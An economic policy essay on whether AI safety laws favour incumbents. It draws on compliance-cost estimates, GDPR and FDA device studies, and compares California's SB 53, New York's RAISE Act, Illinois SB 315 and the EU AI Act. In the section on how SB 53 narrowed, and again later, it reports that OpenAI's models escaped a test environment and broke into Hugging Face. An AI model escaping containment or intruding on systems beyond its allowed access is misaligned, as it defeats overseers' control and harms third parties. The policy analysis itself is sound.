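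The projection also leaves out legal risk, such as fines, and the possibility that a regulator blocks a release. It assumes that any model that fails its first external evaluation passes the second. If there were instead a 1% chance of losing the whole investment because the model never reached the market, the expected loss would be €0.6 million for the smaller model and €20 million for the larger one. The latter is 14 times the larger model's projected compliance cost. Unlike paperwork, this risk grows with the size of the investment, so it doesn't automatically favour large developers, although they can survive such a loss more easily.

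Reporting alone costs much less. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, examines a federal rule proposed under President Biden that would have required frontier developers to file quarterly reports. The Commerce Department expected up to 15 companies to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on compliance, or 333 hours each. At $100.61 an hour, the wage that economists working for California assumed for lawyers, this comes to about $33,500 per company.

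Three industry groups told the department that its estimate was far too low. Rinehart also asked three AI chatbots to estimate the hours. Their answers are weak evidence, but even the highest, 1,140 hours, would cost only about $115,000 at the same wage, a negligible amount for a company training a frontier model.

### The same costs for an application start-up

Most companies affected by AI rules don't train frontier models. The EU's AI Act also regulates "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications, and a small company can build one by adapting someone else's model. The Future Society took its €360,000 estimate for documentation and quality management from the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment. For high-risk systems, the Commission estimated €20,000 to €30,000 for documenting one system and about €330,000 for the quality management system. The Commission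 had little reason to exaggerate these costs, since it had proposed the law.

A study of frontier models and a start-up's complaint can therefore start from the same amount and reach opposite conclusions. The table below compares €360,000 with The Future Society's investment figures and the budgets of two hypothetical start-ups.

| Company | Total investment or budget | €360,000 as a share |
| --- | --- | --- |
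| Developer of a model like GPT-4 | €457 million | 0.08% |
| Developer of a model trained with 10²⁴ operations | €61 million | 0.6% |
| Application start-up with several investors | €5 million | 7% |
| Application start-up in its first year | €1 million | 36% |

Compliance costs of €360,000 can decide whether a start-up enters the market. Suppose a new company expects its hiring software to earn €300,000 over its lifetime, after every cost except compliance. Compliance would turn that into a loss of €60,000, so the company wouldn't launch the product. An established company with ten such products could probably use one €330,000 quality management system for all of them. It would then spend €63,000 per product, €33,000 on the system and €30,000 on documentation, and the same software would still earn €237,000. The established company has this advantage even if it is no more careful than the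 start-up.

A rule can also cost careful firms less, because they may already plan to do some of the work it requires. If the start-up had already planned and budgeted for a quality management system, the law would add only the €30,000 for documentation, and the product would still earn €270,000. Under the flat testing requirement in the first table of invented figures, by contrast, the careful entrant's earlier effort saved it almost nothing. How much a careful entrant saves depends on whether the law accepts its existing work or requires it to start again in an official format.

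Lawmakers can also impose much cheaper duties. California commissioned economists from Berkeley Economic Advising and Research and California State University to estimate the cost of new privacy rules that cover some uses of AI. According to Rinehart, the economists expected a risk assessment to take a business 120 hours and cost $6,768 in the first year. Complying with the rules on automated decisions would take another 240 to 360 hours and cost $21,874 to $32,810. Rinehart points out that many small businesses would have to hire consultants, raising the cost of the risk assessment to $17,760. By these official estimates, an ordinary business could spend more hours on the two California duties than a frontier developer would on the federal reports.

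Costs for start-ups also depend on what the law requires of the companies that supply their models. Article 28b would have required model developers to give the companies using their models the documentation those companies needed to comply. If a hundred start-ups built on one model without that documentation, and each had to spend €50,000 testing it, they would spend €5 million in total. That is about six times what The Future Society expected the developer of a smaller model to spend on all its compliance work. Exempting model developers could therefore make entry harder for the start-ups that depend on them.

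## Before-and-after studies of privacy and medical device rules

Payroll and factory records cover only existing firms, so they can't show how many firms a rule prevented from starting. Researchers can estimate that number by counting new firms before and after a rule change. As in the studies of Europe's carbon market, they also need similar firms or products that the rule did not affect, to show what would have happened without the change.

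Europe's 2018 privacy law and US decisions to review some medical devices less strictly are both useful for studying AI regulation. The privacy law governs a fast-moving digital industry, but it applied to almost everyone at once, so researchers lacked a good comparison group. The US decisions changed the rules for only some devices, so the evidence about them is stronger, although the medical device industry is less like AI.

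### How a privacy law changed websites' choice of vendors

The EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016 and began to enforce it on 25 May 2018. The law gives EU residents rights over their personal data and requires firms to limit how much of it they collect and share. It covers firms anywhere in the world that target EU residents. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of a firm's annual global revenue, whichever is larger, so a firm with annual revenue of €10 million could be fined up to twice that amount.

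Most websites rely on outside vendors to sell advertising, count visitors or host videos, and many of these vendors receive visitors' personal data. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, followed more than 27,000 popular websites through 2018, the year the EU began enforcing its privacy law, the GDPR. They scanned each site 14 times from a connection that appeared to be in France and recorded which vendors it used. In the week after the May enforcement deadline, the average number of vendors per site fell 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4. Three quarters of the drop came within days of the deadline.

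Small vendors lost proportionally more websites than large ones. Johnson and colleagues measured the change in market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which squares each vendor's percentage share of the market and adds the squares. Four vendors with 25% each would score 2,500. If one of them grew to 40% and the others shrank to 20%, the score would be 2,800. For all web vendors together, the index rose by 17% in a week, from 146 to 171. Even the largest vendors lost customers, but their share of the remaining links between websites and vendors grew. The proportion of websites using Facebook fell from 49.8% to 45.0%, while Facebook's share of links rose from 3.4% to 3.6%. Without Google and Facebook, the index would have fallen by 6%.

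The websites' reasons are harder to establish. The index rose by 25 points both among sites that had installed a consent or privacy tool and among sites that hadn't. This counts against the theory that sites asking for consent keep famous vendors because people consent more readily to companies they recognise. Johnson and colleagues suggest instead that large vendors offered either a better product or better compliance, which reduced the website's own legal risk. Some websites had used Google's advertising service alongside a competitor's and then dropped one. They kept Google's 98.9% of the time, even though Google had not joined the industry's system for passing on visitors' consent, which made its service more work to use legally.

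AI buyers could behave the same way. A hospital that becomes legally responsible for the safety of its AI software may prefer a well-known supplier with a large legal department, even if a start-up's product is safer. A safety rule could then favour incumbents even if complying cost the start-up nothing.

Most of the effect on websites faded within months. By the end of 2018, they used as many vendors as before the deadline, and the concentration index was within 1% of its starting point. But in advertising, which regulators had criticised most, websites still used 6.3% fewer vendors and the market was still 6.3% more concentrated. The recovery did not necessarily help the vendors that had lost customers, because websites restored only a third of the links they had cut in the first week, and most of the growth came from vendors they hadn't used before.

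Weak enforcement may explain part of the recovery, since regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020. Johnson and colleagues also examined two later events that probably made enforcement seem more likely: a revision of the industry's consent system in autumn 2020 and a French enforcement deadline in spring 2021. Vendor use fell and concentration rose both times.

The study's main weakness is that it has no comparison group. Websites outside Europe could not serve as one because they also changed how they treated European visitors. Johnson and colleagues also had only one scan from before the deadline. It is hard to think of another cause for a sharp drop within days of a legal deadline, but the recovery over the next six months could have had many causes.

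The results also don't show that careful vendors gained, because Johnson and colleagues did not measure how well each vendor protected personal data. The companies that gained share had a mixed record on privacy. The French regulator fined Google €100 million in December 2020 over its cookies (small files that identify a visitor's browser). In January 2022 it fined Google another €150 million and Facebook €60 million. The law seems to have favoured established vendors for a time, whether or not they were careful.

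### The dispute over missing apps

Entry matters more than concentration in judging whether regulation closes a market. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. The store offered 2.8 million apps at the end of 2017 and about a third fewer a year later. New apps per quarter fell by 47%. Janßen and colleagues attribute both changes to GDPR.

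Janßen and colleagues expect the loss of new apps to do more harm than the withdrawal of existing ones. The owner of an existing app knows what it earns and will withdraw it if that is less than the cost of compliance, so the apps that disappear mostly have few users. The developer of a new app has to guess what it will earn. If nobody can predict which apps will succeed, a law that halves the number of new apps will also prevent about half of the future successes. The data fit this account, because the number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps. They estimate that consumers would eventually lose 32% of the benefit they get from apps.

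They also surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. Developers who had left the business by then could not answer, so the true proportions may be higher.

Researchers at Oxford disputed the findings in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* (2022), arguing that the study lacks a control condition and omits a key variable, Google's own removal of apps, and so probably overestimates the effect on exits. Google was clearing outdated and low-quality apps from its store on a large scale for the first time in ten years. More than 116,000 apps disappeared on a single day, over a month before the law took effect. Apple had been removing old apps all along, and its store lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the deadline.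 Europe also accounted for less than 18% of the Play Store's revenue, so it would be surprising if a European law had caused the loss of a third of the store's apps.

The original paper contains a partial answer, for entry but not for exits. The number of new apps also fell by half in Apple's store, from about 200,000 a quarter until mid-2017 to about 100,000 by late 2018, and Google's clean-up can't explain that. The loss of successful apps is also evidence against the Oxford explanation, since stricter screening for copies and junk should have spared most of the popular ones.

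Entry of new apps had begun to fall on both stores before GDPR took effect in May 2018. Janßen and colleagues interpret this as developers anticipating the law, but a market that was filling up would show the same decline. Without a group of apps that the law didn't cover, nobody can separate the two explanations. The claim that GDPR removed a third of all apps is therefore doubtful. GDPR probably did reduce entry, but by an uncertain amount.

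### Profits at large and small firms

Studies of profits have somewhat better comparisons. Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, compared firms more and less exposed to EU markets, before and after GDPR enforcement began. Technology firms' profits fell by 2.1% but their sales did not, which suggests that the law raised costs without driving customers away. In an earlier version of the study, according to Tech Monitor, profits fell by about 12% at small IT firms and 4.6% at large ones. Even the figure for large firms is more than twice the published average, so the earlier results are more reliable as evidence that small firms lost more than as a measure of how much they lost.

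Koski and Valmari's *Short-term Impacts of the GDPR on Firm Performance* reached a similar conclusion by comparing European companies with American ones between 2014 and 2018. The profit margins of European firms that used a lot of data grew by 1.7 to 3.4 percentage points less than those of their US counterparts, and small and medium-sized firms did worst. Some of the US firms presumably had European customers and had to comply too, in which case the true effect was larger.

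We would expect this pattern if compliance had a fixed cost, but the pattern shows only how the effects varied with firm size. Neither study compares firms that already protected personal data well with firms of the same size that didn't. A careful small firm may have lost much less than the average for its size, or it may have had to pay for the same lawyers and paperwork as everyone else.

### Medical devices after lighter review

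The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Makers of Class I devices generally only have to register their facilities. Makers of Class II devices usually have to show that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Class III devices generally need pre-market approval, usually based on evidence from clinical trials. In a survey of 204 mostly young firms, the average cost of dealing with the FDA was $24 million for a Class II device and $75 million for a Class III device.

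*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) studied what happened when the FDA moved whole types of device to a lower regulatory class. Twelve types, including some soft contact lenses, went from Class III to Class II on the FDA's own initiative. A larger group of simpler products, such as ventilator tubing, went from Class II to Class I. Rogers compared them with several sets of other devices, including some with similar medical uses and some that the FDA moved only later. Before the changes, the devices and their comparison groups had followed similar trends, and firms found the FDA's decisions hard to predict. The table below gives the main results.

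| Outcome | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Innovation | Patents and device submissions up 140–315% | Patents up 62%, but not statistically significant in the preferred comparison |
| New firms entering | Up about 600% | Up 72% |
| Prices of medical procedures that use the devices | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Serious adverse events | No statistically significant rise | Hospitalisations down 61–71% |

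The 600% increase was from a low base. Before the change, an average of one new firm per decade entered the market for each device type, and the increase brought this to about seven. The exact figure is also uncertain because it is based on only twelve device types. The estimated fall in prices depends partly on how Rogers linked devices to procedures. An AI model made the links for the main estimate, and the fall was less than half as large when professional medical coders made them.

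Approval seems to have protected firms that knew how the FDA worked. After devices left Class III, submissions rose by about 850% among firms with the least experience of FDA review and by about 50% among the most experienced. Small firms also increased their patenting more than large ones, but size and experience were unrelated in the data, so these are separate effects. Rogers checked whether the newcomers were subsidiaries that established companies had set up to avoid lawsuits. Only one of 20 new spinal implant makers that appeared after a change in 2008 was a subsidiary.

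Incumbents are familiar with the regulator, which gives them an advantage unrelated to how careful they are. An AI developer that has been through several government evaluations will know which documents the evaluators want and which results worry them. A careful entrant would have to learn this from scratch.

### Why lighter review did not lead to more injuries

Surprisingly, injuries fell after the FDA stopped reviewing Class II devices. Rogers attributes this mainly to liability. In the 1990s, many makers of Class II devices could defend themselves against injury lawsuits by pointing out that the FDA had cleared the product. When a device moved to Class I, its maker lost this defence and faced more legal risk. Inventors then paid more attention to safety, and the probability that a device type had at least one new patent emphasising safety in a given year roughly doubled.

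A later change supports this explanation. In 2015 the FDA deregulated a group of devices whose makers had already lost the legal defence, and safety did not improve. If competition or new designs had caused the earlier improvement, they should have had a similar effect in 2015.

Small firms respond less to liability because a firm can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a design flaw could cause $100 million of harm, and a $500,000 test would reduce the chance of that harm by one percentage point. A firm with $1 billion in assets would save an expected $1 million in damages, so the test is worth buying. A firm with $10 million in assets can lose no more than that, so the test would save it an expected $100,000. The small firm will skip the test unless it cares about safety for other reasons.

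After medical device deregulation, the largest firms were more than 150% more likely to patent a safety improvement. Smaller firms responded less, and their serious adverse events fell by less. A sharply higher share of injury claims against small firms ended in bankruptcy. Deregulation encouraged new firms to enter, but most of the safety gains came from large ones. Rogers suggests requiring small firms to carry liability insurance, which would give insurers a reason to check their safety.

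These results also show how approval can discourage care. A maker that could cite FDA clearance in court had less reason to do more than the FDA required. An AI law that gave developers a similar defence would weaken the reward for exceeding the minimum, and careful developers gain most from that reward.

The age of a product matters too. When a type of device is new, nobody knows all the ways it can fail, so testing before sale can reveal a lot, and makers can't easily tell where to direct their safety work. After decades of use, engineers understand the common failures and have written standards to prevent them. Rogers compared each device type's change in safety with its age when the FDA reclassified it. After reclassification, serious events rose as a share of all reported problems among younger types and fell among older ones. The dividing line was about 30 years for devices leaving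 Class III and 63 years for devices leaving Class II.

Those ages are rough estimates, because Rogers found them by fitting straight lines through a limited number of cases. With another measure of safety, the relationship for devices leaving Class II could easily have been due to chance. For devices leaving Class III, innovation rose most among the youngest types, where lighter review was also most likely to be dangerous.

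The evidence of safety is also weaker for devices that left Class III than for those that left Class II. Rogers' preferred estimate suggests a sizeable rise in hospitalisations, but it is too imprecise to rule out no change. The FDA also chose devices it considered less risky than others in their class, so the results don't show what would have happened if it had relaxed the rules for a device chosen at random.

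### Pioneers and clear guidance

Part of the burden of approval comes from not knowing what the regulator wants. Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, examined three decades of Class III approvals and found that the first device in a new category spent 7.2 months (34%) longer under review than the next one. The published version, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), estimates that a delay of this length costs at least 7% of the total expense of bringing a high-risk device to market.

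The delay seems to have arisen because the FDA and companies had not agreed on which evidence to submit and how to judge it, not because the technology was unfamiliar. For example, companies began applying in 2002 to sell drug-coated stents, which hold arteries open, but the FDA published its criteria for them only in 2008, after it had approved four. The first product in a new category tended to face a longer review even when it was a redesigned version of a device the FDA already knew, such as an implanted defibrillator.

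Stern looked at nine categories of heart device for which the FDA published such criteria. Their reviews became about six months (41%) shorter than those of similar devices without published criteria. The FDA may have chosen categories in which reviews were about to speed up anyway, so the true effect could be smaller. Research on drugs is consistent with Stern's result. Drug trials follow a standard pattern, and the first drug in a market gets through review slightly faster than the second.

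Small firms seem to avoid going first. Firms with limited access to money made up 7–17% of pioneers and 14–23% of followers, depending on which of three definitions is used. The samples are small, and the difference is weakly significant on two definitions and not significant on the third. Still, it makes sense that a firm with little money would wait for a richer competitor to find out what the regulator requires.

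For frontier AI, this could partly offset incumbents' other advantages. Incumbents are usually the first to reach a new level of capability, so they would usually be the first to submit such a model to a new evaluator. Later entrants could learn from those reviews if the evaluator published its criteria. An entrant whose model worked in a new way would have no such reviews to learn from and would bear the burden of going first.

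### Whether the same conditions hold for frontier AI

The device studies mostly examine what happened when rules were removed from established products, while AI lawmakers are adding rules to a new product. Europe recently tightened its device rules, so it should be a better comparison, but *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* notes that until 2026, the evidence that the resulting delays reduce innovation came largely from manufacturers' own reports.

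The effect on entry would probably be smaller for AI if compliance costs were the only obstacle. Based on the survey's averages, moving from Class III to Class II saved a device maker about $51 million. That is roughly thirty times what The Future Society projected the developer of a very large AI model would spend on compliance, and that developer would spend far more on everything else. An AI law that required evidence as expensive as a clinical trial could have an effect closer to the one Rogers found.

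Delay could matter more for AI than for devices. Stern estimates that the maker of a pioneering device has the market to itself for about three to four years, so a delay of 7.2 months shortens that period by up to a fifth. If an AI model stays ahead of its competitors for only six months, a two-month review shortens its lead by a third.

Lighter review was safe mainly for devices that had been in use for decades, whereas large language models in their present form are less than ten years old. Developers also replace their leading models so often that experience with one only partly applies to the next. Unlike a new version of ventilator tubing, which does much the same thing as the old one, a new AI model may be able to do things that no earlier model could.

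Years on the market may be the wrong measure, though, because experience with popular AI models accumulates much faster than experience with medical devices. If a chatbot often gives wrong answers about tax, millions of people will see them within days. Developers and regulators might learn about such faults in a few years, rather than the decades it took with devices. But for rare failures, heavy use doesn't show how a model would behave in a situation that has never arisen, such as an AI-assisted pandemic, and there are no past cases from which to write a standard.

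Liability also works better for some AI harms than for others. A patient with a faulty hip implant knows who made it, and the largest manufacturers can pay. Rogers mentions one settlement of $1 billion. Some AI harms are similar, such as a company's customer-service model leaking a bank's records, but many others are hard to trace to one company. A catastrophe could also cause more damage than any developer can pay for. If a model contributed to $10 trillion of damage, a developer worth $1 trillion could pay at most a tenth of it. For risks of that size, even the largest AI company is in the same position as the small device maker that can skip the test because it couldn't pay the damages anyway.

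The device evidence therefore gives some support for relying on liability instead of approval for common, traceable failures of AI products, but very little for the catastrophic risks that frontier AI laws mainly address. The choice also affects which careful developers benefit. Where liability works, it penalises careless incumbents because they have assets to lose. It restrains careless start-ups much less, so a careful start-up that pays for testing would still have to compete with similar-sized rivals that don't.

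## Who the first frontier AI laws cover and what has followed

The first frontier AI laws rely mostly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a document explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and then follow it. None of the laws requires developers to get approval before releasing a model, as makers of high-risk medical devices must, and the American ones give injured people no new right to sue. California, New York and Illinois have passed nearly the same law, while the EU's rules cover more models and carry much larger fines. Only the Californian and EU rules are already in force, so there is little experience to judge the laws by.

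### California's two tiers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold in Anthropic's federal proposal. A startup that adapts another company's model appears to fall outside the law, because the law counts only the computing power that the developer itself used.

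*SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection written shortly before the bill passed, describes two tiers of duties based on a developer's revenue. Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, giving facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

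The fuller duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. These developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model is dangerous, what they do about it, and whether outsiders check their work. They must summarise their risk assessments with each release. They must also send the state a confidential summary, about every three months, of any assessment of risks from models they use internally.

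The penalty section, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, allows the attorney general to seek up to $1 million per violation from a "large frontier developer" but does not mention smaller ones. So a smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under this section.

Compliance costs are mostly fixed but probably low. The proposed federal reporting rule discussed earlier would have cost about $33,500 per company, according to the official estimate. Even if complying with SB 53 costs ten times as much, a company at the $500 million revenue threshold would spend only about 0.07% of its revenue on it.

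The law puts less pressure on a careless incumbent than its list of duties suggests, because it doesn't set a minimum level of safety. Each developer decides what to promise, and the state can fine it for breaking those promises. A careful company that commits to demanding tests therefore takes on more risk of a fine than a company that promises little. The maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the law's revenue threshold and 0.01% for one with revenue of $10 billion.

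Publicity may matter more than fines. The toxic chemical disclosures discussed earlier seem to have pushed the worst performers to improve, but all the companies published the same kind of figure. AI developers write their frameworks in their own terms, which makes them hard for customers to compare. According to the committee's analysis, the reports that developers already publish about their models have a similar problem, because they vary so much in detail that some models can seem inherently safer than others when they are not.

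### How the law became narrower

SB 53 replaced a much stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the earlier bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to pay for yearly independent audits. Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for later violations.

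The first versions of SB 53 were also stricter than the final one. To address opposition, legislators raised the revenue threshold for the fuller duties from $100 million to $500 million, dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to the committee's analysis.

These changes benefit different firms. The higher revenue threshold helps growing developers, careful or not. Dropping the audits removed what was probably the largest fixed cost, but it also deprived careful developers of a way to prove that they keep their promises. The lower maximum fine mainly helps careless firms. Suppose a careless developer has a 50% chance of incurring the maximum fine and a careful one has a 5% chance. The cut saves the careless developer an expected $4.5 million and the careful one $450,000.

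Legislators also narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not apply and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. Under the final definition, losing control of a model counts as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, has since asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

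### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act went through a similar process after it became law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Wiley Rein, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses California's two thresholds, 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue.

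The original Act applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power. The amendment replaced this spending test with a revenue test, which moved heavily funded companies with few sales into the lighter tier. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* adds that the amendment cut the maximum fines by nine tenths, leaving $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for any later one.

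New York also has some requirements that California lacks. Developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours, and large ones must disclose their owners every two years and help pay for a new oversight office. How the office divides its costs will affect how much the smallest of these large developers pay. If it spent $10 million a year and five developers paid equal shares, a company at the $500 million revenue threshold would pay $2 million, or 0.4% of its revenue. If the five paid in proportion to revenue and together earned $100 billion, the same company would pay $50,000.

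Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). The law includes the audits that California dropped, requiring an independent auditor to check each large developer's compliance every year from January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). An outside audit of financial controls typically added $219,000 to listed companies' fees. Even if an AI audit cost five times as much, that would be only about 0.2% of revenue for a company at the law's revenue threshold. The auditor will check whether a developer obeys the law and follows its own framework, not whether its models are safe.

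Because the three states use nearly the same template, a developer can write one framework for all of them. Davis Wright Tremaine calls this a de facto national standard. Three different sets of required tests would have multiplied the fixed cost of compliance without necessarily improving safety.

### The EU's lower threshold

The EU's AI Act covers more companies because it has no revenue test for general-purpose models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares the American and European rules, describes two levels of duties. Developers of models trained with at least 10²³ operations must document them and have a copyright policy. Above 10²⁵ operations, they must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. A startup with no sales therefore has the same duties as Google if its model is above the 10²⁵ threshold.

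Developers can show they comply by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that spells out these broad duties. The Code calls for outside evaluation of the most capable models but allows exceptions, for example when a model is similar to one already considered safe. An established developer can probably use that exception more easily, because it has earlier models to compare with and knows them in detail.

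The following table compares the four laws.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Same | Same | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations, or of smaller models the EU designates |
| Outside checks | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used them | Same | Yearly audit | In the voluntary Code, with exceptions |
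| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on severity |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |

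The number of developers the European threshold covers is uncertain. One estimate put the number of models above 10²⁵ operations at about 33, while the Code's drafters expected its safety chapter to apply to 5 to 15 providers. Both figures can be right, since eleven providers with three models each would account for all 33. But CSIS, using data from the research group Epoch AI, counted only about 18 models above the threshold in May 2026, three of them above 10²⁶.

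Those three were xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, all released in 2025. The list is almost certainly incomplete, because it includes no newer models and none from Google or Anthropic. Outsiders have to estimate training computing power from what developers disclose, so they can't reliably tell which companies the laws cover or catch a developer that understates its figures to stay below a threshold.

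The EU has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million, which would be harder to ignore than California's $1 million. But the maximum is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. For a startup with a turnover of €50 million, that is 30% of turnover, although regulators need not impose the maximum.

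The Act also gives developers more time to bring older models into compliance, with a deadline of August 2027 for models that were on the market before August 2025. This resembles the lighter treatment of old power plants under US air pollution rules, but it should help incumbents less, because developers replace AI models much sooner than utilities replace power plants.

The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, has postponed other parts of the Act. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the rules for some high-risk systems will now start in December 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products in August 2028. The delay mostly helps companies that apply AI in areas such as hiring, including the startups for which the projected €360,000 compliance cost was a heavy burden. But it disadvantages firms that prepared early, because a careful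 startup that had already paid for a quality management system must now compete with rivals that can put off the expense for more than a year.

### Thresholds as a way to spare entrants

The American thresholds largely remove the barrier to entry that critics fear, because a new developer can reach the frontier before the fuller duties apply. But revenue is a poor measure of whether a company is new to AI, and computing power is an imperfect measure of danger. The table below shows how the rules would treat four hypothetical companies.

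| Company | Training operations | Revenue last year | California and New York | EU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Established AI developer | 5 × 10²⁶ | $10 billion | Full duties | Full duties |
| New laboratory with $5 billion from investors | 5 × 10²⁶ | None | Short report and incident reports | Full duties |
| Retail chain's new AI division | 2 × 10²⁶ | $50 billion | Full duties | Full duties |
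| Small developer with an unusually efficient model | 9 × 10²⁴ | $20 million | None | Basic duties, unless the EU designates the model |

The main reason to criticise SB 53's revenue test is that a new laboratory could have a model as dangerous as an established developer's, and enough money to test it, yet not have to publish a safety framework. A careless laboratory would then gain an advantage over a careful incumbent, as in the model by Jagadeesan and colleagues, where the entrant benefits from a looser safety limit. The test also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so it is slow to cover a company whose sales are growing quickly. Anthropic's federal proposal avoids most of this problem by counting research spending as well as revenue.

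The retail chain, by contrast, is new to the AI market but has full duties from the start because the laws count its affiliates' revenue. It can easily pay to comply, so the rule is unlikely to keep it out.

A threshold also creates a cliff, because a growing company takes on all the new duties at once when it crosses. The cliff should discourage growth much less here than France's 50-employee threshold did. Suppose full compliance costs $1 million a year and a developer keeps 20% of each extra dollar of revenue as profit. The developer would lose money by crossing the threshold only if it expected to end up less than $5 million above it, which is 1% of its revenue. A more expensive duty, such as delaying a model's release for months of testing, would create a much higher cliff.

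Small developers are harder to deal with. When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom warned that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. CSIS gives the example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose R1 model reportedly cost only $6 million, although the experiments behind it seem to have cost far more. A Michigan bill tries to include such cases by covering models that cost more than $5 million in computing power if their developer spent at least $100 million on models over the previous year. It would still leave out developers that spent less than that.

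Thresholds also become less accurate over time. If the computing power needed for a given capability halved every year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years. Models with that capability would then be far below the American threshold and only just above the European one. Cheaper chips would also let more companies train ordinary models above 10²⁶. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that critics of SB 1047 thought a fixed threshold could end up covering routine development while missing smaller models with worrying capabilities.

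A reasonable defence of computing thresholds is that, if new capabilities appear first in the largest models, the thresholds cover the developers that reach them first. By the time a small company can match those capabilities, regulators and other developers may know how to test for the dangers. This wouldn't help much if a capability became dangerous as soon as many companies had it, because small companies would still be exempt.

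Updating the thresholds can reduce the errors but makes the rules somewhat less predictable. The EU can designate a smaller model directly and can consider other signs of importance, such as whether it has 10,000 registered business users. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year from January 2027, but only the legislature can make them. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general adjust the definition. An official who can decide quickly is more likely to cover a dangerous small model in time, but a startup can plan more easily for a fixed number. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists which companies to cover among the choices California still faces as it puts SB 53 into practice.

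### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed deciding which companies to regulate based on features of the whole company, such as its yearly spending on AI research and development, instead of the computing power used for a particular model. The duties would apply to the company's conduct, including how it protects its models from theft and uses them internally. Ball has since joined OpenAI.

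One advantage of regulating companies rather than models is that a company is easier to define. Developers keep training their models after release, combine them with other software and give them more computing power when they run, so it can be unclear where one model ends and the next begins. Some dangers also arise before release. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing, before there was a new product that a release rule could cover.

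A spending test would cover the new laboratory in the table above, and a frontier developer would find it harder to avoid by training more efficiently. It would exempt small companies, even those that adapt very large models. However, it would not cover a small, careless developer with a dangerous model, and it could cover a large company whose AI products pose little risk.

SB 53 already mixes the two approaches. The computing power used to train a model brings its developer under the law, but the developer's revenue determines most of its duties, and its framework has to cover internal use. Adding a spending test, or replacing the revenue test with one, would therefore be a fairly small change.

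Spending, revenue and computing power indicate how large a company is, not how careful it is, so under either version a careful developer has the same duties as a careless one of the same size. None of these laws reduces a developer's duties for a good safety record.

### What developers and regulators have done

When the Code of Practice opened for signature in the summer of 2025, more than two dozen companies signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is weak evidence that a developer is careful, because several signatories were small firms with no frontier models, so the safety chapter required nothing of them, and Meta has to obey the Act whether it signs or not.

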